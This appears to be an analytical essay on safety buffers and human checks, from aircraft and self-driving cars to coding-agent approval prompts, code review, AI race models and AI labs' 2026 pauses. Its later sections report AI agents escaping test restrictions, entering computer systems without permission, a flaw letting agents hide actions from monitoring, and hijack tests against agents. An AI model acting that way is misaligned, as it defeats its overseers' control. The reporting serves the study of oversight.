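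A hypothetical example illustrates Sagan's concern about a common cause of failure. Suppose an outside attack on a plant without guards has a 20% chance of succeeding, and each guard added cuts the remaining chance by a tenth. Each guard also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping the attackers, and one traitor is enough for an attack to succeed. The total risk is about 8% with 10 guards and just under 4% with 29, but it rises to nearly 6% with 60, because a traitor is then much more likely than a successful attack from outside.

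Sagan also expected guards to shirk when they think others are keeping watch, and plant managers to take more risks when they feel well protected, as drivers may with better brakes. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Like the simulations of drift, this shows only that the reasoning is consistent.

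Bunn adds in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that guards in a larger force may feel less valued, and cites interviews suggesting that this happened at some American plants after September 2001. Yet Bunn rejects the conclusion that more guards are useless, and says instead that the number needs careful thought, which Sagan accepts. In the example, a plant with 10 guards should still hire more.

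Some traders feared that circuit breakers would have a similar effect, with people rushing to sell because they expected trading to stop. In 2016, an advisory committee suggested raising the first trigger from 7% to 10%, because selling in China had intensified as the market neared such a limit. The MWCB Working Group found no sign of this on the four days in March 2020 when prices fell more than 7%. On those days, prices settled at various levels short of the next trigger at 13%. Four days are little evidence, but the fear can at least be tested against price data.

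Sagan's objection applies best to protections that act, such as guards, alarms and extra engines. A four-engine aircraft has twice as many engine shutdowns as a twin with the same engines, although it handles each one better. Reserve fuel, empty beds and bank capital are mostly passive. They can make people careless, but they don't carry the risk of betrayal that guards do, or set off false alarms.

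### Conditions for survival

These cases, together with earlier ones, suggest five conditions that may help a buffer last or allow people to reduce it safely.

| Condition | Cases in favour | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| The buffer costs little while idle | Circuit breakers | Reserve fuel is expensive and lasted. California's masks were cheap, and many expired |
| One rule binds all rivals | Circuit breakers, reserve fuel, twin-engine limits, Texas's winter rules | Bank capital |
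| Someone outside the firm decides on removal | Circuit breakers, reserve fuel, twin-engine limits | Bank capital. Toyota kept its chips by choice |
| People can see the margin shrink | Reserve fuel, twin-engine limits | Bank capital |
| Losses fall on whoever decides | Toyota's chips | Regulators who kept reserve fuel lose little in a crash |

A buffer is more likely to last if it costs little to keep idle, but low cost can't be essential, since airlines have paid for reserve fuel for decades. A rule that binds all airlines explains that case better, because it stops a careless airline from undercutting a careful one by carrying less fuel. Texas's power plants also coped better with cold once the state required them to protect against it.

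A common rule also gives rivals a shared interest in changing it, so when a buffer depends on a rule, the pressure to cut it may shift from managers to regulators. No bank could gain an advantage by quietly holding less capital than the law required, but all the largest banks gained when three agencies jointly lowered the requirement in November 2025. That decision reduced the buffer at all of them at once, whereas separate firms would have cut theirs one at a time.

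Leaving the decision to an outsider isn't enough either. The FAA oversaw both the twin-engine programme and Alaska Airlines' maintenance, and it did much better with the first. For the twin-engine programme, it had a shutdown rate for the world fleet, a threshold fixed in advance and the power to withdraw approval. For the jackscrews, it had few measurements to check against a limit. This suggests that a regulator needs a measurement of the danger as well as authority over the buffer.

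Bank capital is visible in a weaker sense than reserve fuel. Forty-five minutes of reserve fuel will keep a plane flying for roughly that long, but a bank's accounts show only how much capital it has, not how much it will need.

There is little evidence here that losses should fall on whoever decides, and most of it comes from Toyota, which paid for its suppliers' chips and would have lost production without them. The injury studies also support the idea, since injuries at firms under pressure to meet profit forecasts rose less where they cost the firms more.

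Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, especially when circuit breakers, reserve fuel and the twin-engine limits each meet several. The cases are also well known because their buffers lasted or their margins shrank in public. Two come from aviation, where accidents are easy to notice and one agency has authority over every American airline. A fairer test would start with all the safety margins that regulators required in, say, 1990, and find out which still exist, who removed the others, and what happened afterwards.

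## Human checks on deployed AI systems

A person who supervises an AI system is also a buffer. The company pays her even when the system works properly and she adds nothing to its output. Companies have used three such checks long enough to see what happens to them: safety drivers in self-driving cars, programmers who approve an AI agent's commands one by one, and colleagues who review new code before it is deployed.

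A company can remove a human check or give the job to a machine. The person doing the check may also stop paying attention while still sitting in the seat or clicking the button. All of these changes save time or money. Replacing the person can also improve safety if the machine does the job better.

### Uber's second operator

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if the software failed. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator's phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would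 have had two to four seconds to prevent the crash, but the operator looked up about one second before it.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made the notes simple enough for the driver to enter, and moved to one operator per car. It told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars. The same number of operators can cover twice as many shifts alone as in pairs, and Uber used the labour it saved for more testing, much as hospitals fill new beds with more patients. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people per car.

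The tablet took over the second operator's official job, but the NTSB points out that a second person could also notice a hazard, and that her presence reminded the driver to watch the road. A manager comparing the tablet with the laptop could easily have concluded that nothing was missing. The tablet also gave the remaining operator a new reason to look away.

If two people each look away from the road 34% of the time, independently, both look away at once about 12% of the time. The second operator had a laptop to watch and so probably looked away more than 34% of the time, but few people would stream a television show next to a colleague whose notes go to the same supervisor.

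Uber had weakened other protections. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber switched both off whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. The car's automatic brakes prevented the collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three.

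Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The software calculated that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash.

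The engineers who held back the brakes relied on an alert operator, while others at Uber made an alert operator less likely. Rasmussen's three managers make the same mistake. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, so it knew about the danger. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but Uber could not tell from a long uneventful record whether operators were watching.

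The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment as contributing factors. It did not claim that a second operator would certainly have prevented the crash. But going from two operators to one removed a check, because no machine took over the second person's job of watching the road.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had reversed most of these decisions. Two people rode in each car, and a camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's automatic braking could stay enabled. Uber had disabled the braking because of this radar conflict, which it resolved in at most nine months once it had a strong reason to.

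### Driverless cars at Waymo and Tesla

The NTSB's findings also contain an argument against relying on safety drivers. Research in several industries shows that people monitor automation poorly, and do worse when it rarely fails. Suppose a car needs rescuing once every 1,000 miles and its driver succeeds 90% of the time. Over a million miles, she prevents 900 crashes. If better software needs rescuing only once every 100,000 miles, and boredom cuts her success rate to 50%, she prevents five crashes over the same distance for the same wages.

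Safety drivers' wages are a large part of the cost of a robotaxi ride. Early in 2026, Electrek reported that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had about 2,500 vehicles and provided about 400,000 paid rides a week. If each car ran 16 hours a day with a safety driver who cost $30 an hour, the drivers would cost $8.4 million a week, or $21 a ride. A company that kept them would pay for both a driver, as an ordinary taxi firm does, and the self-driving equipment.

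Waymo removes its safety drivers one city at a time. Dnistran (2025), in *Waymo’s Autonomous Taxis Are Coming To Five More U.S. Cities*, reported that the company had removed them in Miami before offering paid rides there, with four more cities to follow within weeks. In July 2026, Waymo announced the same step for Las Vegas, San Diego, Tampa and Denver, with its employees as the first passengers. Electrek noted that safety drivers had been riding in several of these cities for months. By then anyone could hail a driverless Waymo in more than ten cities. But when the company began testing its software in a new model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, it put safety drivers in those cars.

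This step-by-step procedure resembles the approval of twin-engine aircraft for ocean flights. The main difference is that a regulator decided on those flights, whereas Waymo points to a safety review with published criteria. In 2019, the NTSB criticised the federal government for relying on voluntary safety reports from self-driving car developers and for not evaluating those reports. Only 16 developers had submitted a report, while 62 held permits to test in California.

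Waymo's evidence is still far better than anything Uber had. Waymo reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. It calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. In Waymo's safety data, the 95% reduction amounts to 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about three and human drivers would have had about 58. Luck can't explain this gap, because even if Waymo's true average over that distance were nine such crashes, it would be about 85% below the human figure.

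The company calculated these figures itself, and Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider its data incomplete. A peer-reviewed study of 56 million driverless miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than the human benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The cars could be as dangerous as ordinary drivers only if that advantage were mostly an error in the benchmark.

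The figures are less informative about the effect of removing the specialists. Measuring that would require comparing driverless Waymos with the same cars carrying a specialist. If specialists would have prevented two of the three serious crashes, removing them tripled the number, even though the cars were still far safer than ordinary traffic. So Waymo is safer for passengers who would otherwise have ridden with a human driver, but how much safety was lost by removing the specialist as a second check, if any, is unknown.

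Waymo also has little safety data in any new city. Its benchmark implies that human drivers have one serious crash about every 4.7 million miles. Waymo had driven 8.6 million driverless miles in Atlanta, and average drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so even a perfect record there would prove little. In its newest cities, the company has to assume that its results in Phoenix or San Francisco also apply.

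Tesla has gone more slowly. Its robotaxi service operated in Austin and San Francisco early in 2026, but Electrek reported that staff still supervised most of it, either in the cars or from vehicles that followed them. So even when a car's driver's seat is empty, the company may still be paying someone in a following vehicle to check on it.

By Waymo's benchmark, a company would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer than average drivers. Miles driven with a human supervisor can't fully count toward that total, because the supervisor may have prevented a crash. A company therefore has to remove the supervisor to get the best evidence that removal is safe, which is a good reason to start with few cars in a limited area.

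### Approval prompts

A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In an hour, it can fix a fault that would take a person a day, but it can also delete the wrong files. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to show an approval prompt before each action unless the user had changed the settings.

Programmers gave up this check gradually. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of millions of interactions with its agents. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

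Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every action and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This makes sense, because someone who approves each action in advance has little left to interrupt. But interruption protects less well than prior approval against a command that does its damage in a second. Many interruptions also had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

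The rise in automatic approval doesn't prove that experience made people careless, either. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's account, cautions that manual approval was the default, so some users may have been changing the setting to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start than people who gave up after ten.

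By August there was more direct evidence that the check had weakened. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The 97% figure is ambiguous on its own, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of commands if only 3% were bad, and Anthropic accepts that most were probably routine. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, the company needed to know how they responded to dangerous ones.

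### The experiment with planted commands

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. In each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace most prompts blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

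The company also reported how often the two disagreed, from which the remaining figures in the table follow.

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

In this experiment the testers added very little to the automated check, although defence in depth would suggest keeping both. Together the two would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone. The automated check missed 116 commands, and the testers would have caught about 17 of them if they had spotted these at the same rate as the rest, so they evidently tended to miss the same commands as the automated check.

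The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they grew tired or fell into habit, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A programmer who answers 200 prompts a day, at five seconds each, spends 17 minutes on them and is well past 50 prompts for most of the day.

It can be sensible to stop reading. A prompt is worth its cost only if

c < p × d × L

where c is the cost of the time it takes, p is the chance that the command is dangerous, d is the chance that the person notices, and L is the loss if the command runs. Suppose the programmer's time costs $60 an hour, so that five seconds cost about 8 cents, and one command in 10,000 would do $5,000 of damage. A perfect reader would save 50 cents per prompt. At the testers' average of 13.6%, the saving is less than 7 cents, and after 50 prompts it falls to 2.5 cents. As agents make fewer mistakes, p falls too,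 and the prompts become even harder to justify unless people get better at reading them.

Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers could still choose. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week, again for individual and team plans. Enterprise administrators would be notified before the change reached them. Users can still switch back to manual approval.

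### Whether the automated check is safer

The experiment is good evidence that replacing the prompts improved safety, but Anthropic was testing its own product. The company also gains when customers let its agents work for longer, and it reports that teams using the automated check complete about 25% more changes to their software. The testers worked in an artificial environment and would lose nothing if they approved a bad command. A programmer who knows her project might notice at once that a command would delete last month's work. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, though they didn't know what the study measured.

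If real programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch 41%, less than half the share the automated check caught. That comparison depends on the planted commands being typical of real dangers. The automated check may do worse on rare mistakes that nobody thought to include.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. An AI model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which method to use and may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs. The comparison would also be skewed if the safety system flagged more harmless sessions from one group, since that would lower the group's rate of harm without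 making its users any safer.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the automated check with artificial attacks and found some weaknesses. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded against any of three Claude models with the check on. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without it, or about two in 2,160 if each model faced all 720 attempts, so the test is weaker evidence for the check than it seems.

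Risk compensation could cancel the safety gain, as it did for Munich's taxi drivers. In the experiment, people let through 86% of the dangerous commands and the automated check let through 11%. With the automated check, agents would therefore have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for as many to get through as under manual approval. A 25% rise in output is far too small to cause that increase, but agents that run all night on larger tasks might eventually do so.

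A single automated check used by many companies also creates a common cause of failure. Different people overlook different things on different days, but if the check can't recognise a certain dangerous command, it will miss that command at every company that uses it. The number of accidents could fall while the chance of many companies having the same accident in the same week rises.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and its data suggest that they can do so usefully if they aren't asked too often. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. Many of those plans were probably rejected over taste or efficiency rather than danger, but the rejections show that people were reading them. For ordinary work, the approval prompt had largely become a formality before Anthropic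 replaced it, so the replacement should be compared with the checking people actually did. By that standard, it probably made Claude Code safer.

### Code review under a mandate to double output

At most software companies, a programmer submits each set of changes as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the product. Reviewers look for mistakes and learn how the new code works. Coding agents make it much faster to write pull requests, but human reviewers still read at about the same speed.

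*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines an unnamed software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their monthly completed pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests, and their number had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

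Human review also became shallower. He and colleagues counted a review as substantive if the reviewer wrote at least one comment, and the share of pull requests with such a review fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without commenting. Reviewers may approve without comment because they read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, but with more pull requests to review, they have less time to read each one.

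The percentages alone don't show how the counts changed, because the total number of pull requests was growing. The table converts them to counts for a company that started with 1,000 pull requests a month and grew at the same rate as this one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| With a written human comment | 390 | about 650 |
| With an automated review | 190 | about 2,600 |
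| With no human review at all | 110 | about 990 |

People did more substantive reviews than before, but the amount of code that nobody except its author had checked grew about ninefold. To keep the share of substantive reviews at 39%, reviewers would have had to do nearly twice as many as they did. Growth used up most of this buffer, as it did on PJM's grid. Late in the period, the company also chose to let AI review and approve some changes automatically.

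Quality did not get worse on the available measures. The share of pull requests that undid a change already in the product fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If automated review had been letting through many serious errors, some should have appeared in these figures.

A constant share is less reassuring when output triples, because there are then three times as many failures for customers to run into. The number of pull requests per developer that undid an earlier change rose by about 40%. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss many defects and outages, and can't show whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. A company may discover only years later that nobody understands a part of its product, perhaps when that part breaks and needs a quick repair. Automated review could catch every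 fault and still leave this problem, because it doesn't teach a colleague how the code works.

The findings come from one company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI, and the review figures show a trend but don't prove its cause. They are consistent with AI replacing human review for the many changes it now reviews, and with human review being partly hollowed out where people approve more changes without comment. No experiment has tested this replacement, as one did for the approval prompts. Nobody has reported how many faults the company's human and automated reviewers would each have caught in the same code.

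The company could find out by planting known faults in a sample of pull requests, with a safeguard to keep them out of the product, and counting how many each kind of reviewer catches. If the automated reviewers did as well on code as Anthropic's check did on commands, the company could safely let people skip reviewing many routine changes. He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go without human review, and set targets for how much and how thoroughly people review as well as for output. This company's only official target was the number of completed pull requests, which skipping a review could only help to meet.

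## Safety margins in the development of AI models

A company that uses AI to write or review its code also relies on whatever checks the developer ran before releasing the model. A developer's buffers include the weeks it spends testing a new model, the thresholds a model must meet before release, and promises to stop work if the safeguards aren't good enough. All of these take time. An idle buffer costs a factory mostly rent and interest, but a developer that tests for an extra month also risks a rival releasing a better model first.

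### A race in which caution costs places

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem as a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

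Each team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the safe AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so when μ is large, capability matters more than cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of watching a rival win, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop lowering their safety when the gain equals the loss, which gives

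s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if μ is at least en.

Greater enmity lowers safety because it makes beating a rival more valuable. Adding teams also lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by cutting corners but just as much to gain. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
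|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The most capable team then always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the next team divided by e, the enmity between teams, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore takes the fewest precautions when the race is close.

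Adding teams doesn't always increase the chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, e is 0.5 and skill matters much more (μ = 5), the chance is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. It falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Armstrong and colleagues mention several possible refinements, such as uncertain estimates of capability and different levels of enmity between teams. More importantly, their model has only one race with one winner, while real developers release AI models every few months, can learn from a rival's accident, and may lose customers after their own. Safety also never helps a team win in the model, but real customers may prefer an AI that reliably does what they ask. These simplifications probably make the model too pessimistic. However, it includes only the teams' own losses, and a disaster would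 mostly hurt people outside the race.

### An experiment with an unsafe shortcut

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simulated race to develop AI. It analysed the choices of 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person ran an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and brought a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so a game lasted nine rounds on average.

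The player whose company was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even with a maximum setback chance of 90%, an occasional Unsafe choice could raise a player's score considerably. Two players who choose Safe for nine rounds tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, she wins by half a step and has a 10% chance of a setback, so she earns about 99 points on average, while her rival gets less than 9.

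Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before the experiment, and the results supported none of them. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their attitude to risk, measured in a separate test, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, but patterns found this way are weaker evidence because a search through many will find some by chance.

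Players most clearly tended to copy each other. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The effect of falling behind was less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step behind raised the odds of Unsafe by about a third in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048), but in another version, which left out each player's first choice, the effect was smaller and could easily be chance (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates pointed the other way, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

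The experiment therefore gives more support to the fear of copying than to the fear of falling behind, which gave the paper its title. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models played similar races, also found no general rule about position, because the models responded to it differently. The experiment probably understates the danger in one respect, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

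### Shorter tests and conditional promises

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, after previously allowing months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That is a reasonable defence, since a faster test is no worse if it finds the same faults.

But some dangers take time to find. If the time testers need to discover a dangerous ability follows an exponential distribution with an average of thirty days, they have a more than 99% chance of finding it within six months but only a 21% chance within a week. To do as well in a week, they would have to work about 26 times as fast. Automation may make this possible for questions the testers already know how to ask, but it is less likely to help with dangers nobody has thought of. The number of days alone isn't enough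 to determine how much protection OpenAI lost.

That month OpenAI also revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards that dangerous models need. A new clause allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

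This resembles a strategy that Fernández Domingos and Han call Conditionally Safe, in which a player starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. In their theoretical model, it was the only equilibrium strategy when the maximum risk was 90%. Such a policy can discourage a rival from cutting safeguards, because any advantage would be temporary. But it also lets one careless company lower the standards of several careful ones. OpenAI's promise to announce any change helps because it makes it harder for standards to fall unnoticed.

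Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped this unconditional promise and said it would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Its main reason was that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced models.

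Anthropic's condition matches the behaviour of the leading team in the race model, which is careful only in proportion to its lead. The new policy protects least when the race is close, which is when the old promise would have protected most. Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little. But it also earns more if it continues, so outsiders have reason to ask for evidence beyond the company's own judgment.

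### The pauses of 2026

Despite these looser promises, both companies paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training and held back its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. These measures followed incidents in which the companies' AI agents escaped test restrictions or entered computer systems without permission.

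The September pause lasted less than two weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had tightened security and blocked internet access. OpenAI had also set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The pause therefore served partly as a test that found weaknesses before an accident exposed them. But earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

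The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests. A release threshold therefore stopped the model before the public used it. The decision presumably cost OpenAI sales, and nobody outside the company can see what harm it prevented.

Unlike the previous delay, Anthropic's next one was not forced by an incident. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the start of pre-training for its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei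 said the company wanted stronger safeguards first, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

Dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects continue and will make up part of the lost time. A delay leaves few computers idle, because a developer can use them for safety research or to serve customers. The main disadvantage of a delay is that rivals may gain on the developer, depending on what they do. When OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in August, neither gave the other much of an advantage, though Google or Meta could have gained on both.

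Anthropic is unusually able to afford the delay, having raised $81.3 billion in a public share sale on 19 November. But it now also has shareholders who expect growth every quarter, and Caskey and Ozel found more injuries in other industries under that kind of pressure. The November delay is good evidence that a developer will sometimes pay for a safety margin without an accident to prompt it. However, it came within weeks of a record share sale, so it is not a hard test of whether the developer will keep doing so.

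### Why one lab's restraint achieves little

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down together. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the other large AI developers expressed support within hours. The race model supports this approach. If all teams must meet the same level of safety, every team's score falls by the same amount and the most capable team still wins. A common minimum of 0.9 would cap the chance of disaster at 10% without changing any team's rank.

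*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines the speed of the AI race with a model in which labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The dangerous period begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge accumulates with time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control it. In the model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level by almost two-thirds. But a slower lab also spends more months with systems that are already dangerous, so slowing down helps only if the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure.

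Three racing labs take 18 months to get through the dangerous period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule set the pace for all of them, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4%. Requiring every lab to use 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5%, while the race continued, would lower the chance only to 54%. If only one lab chooses to slow down, its rivals slow only partway, so the industry gets only part of the benefit.

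These figures illustrate an argument and can't predict what would happen. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would spend half their computing on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, not how strong it is. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, competition explains less of the difference between racing and a common pace. Still, the result partly supports Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise. It also suggests that a pause by one lab does some good, since rivals in the model slow down somewhat rather than speed up.

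In Gan's model, if every lab published its discoveries immediately, all of them would slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. This seems to contradict the finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models involve different kinds of information. In the older model, teams learn how far ahead their rivals are but can't catch up, while in Gan's they receive the discoveries themselves. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

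Competitors who agree to slow down may also break the law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports on a suit that subscribers to the companies' AI services filed in California on 18 September. The subscribers argue that the public statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to each company slowing down by itself, but competition will discourage that kind of restraint, according to both models. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government to mediate discussions between companies about slowing down, or at least allow them. A law that set one limit for everyone, as the aviation rules on reserve fuel do, would avoid the problem.

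### The White House accord and binding law

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, so that they don't, for example, enter other computer systems in unintended ways.
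2. An internal team that verifies the controls and fixes problems.
3. An outside auditor who assesses them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that reads the audit reports and enforces repairs.

This is defence in depth on paper, but most of it doesn't exist yet. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. The accord has no formal means of enforcement. If the companies also choose and pay their own auditors, an auditor who demands more than its competitors may lose the customer, which is the problem Rasmussen saw with ship insurers.

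The accord also sets no limit on how fast labs develop new models, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before, and the race doesn't slow. The accord could still reduce the danger if audits lead companies to spend more on safety.

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. Developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with $50 billion in sales could be fined $1.5 billion, so skipping the work no longer saves money if the Commission is likely to notice. The law doesn't set a common pace for development, and regulators need enough expertise to recognise a bad evaluation.

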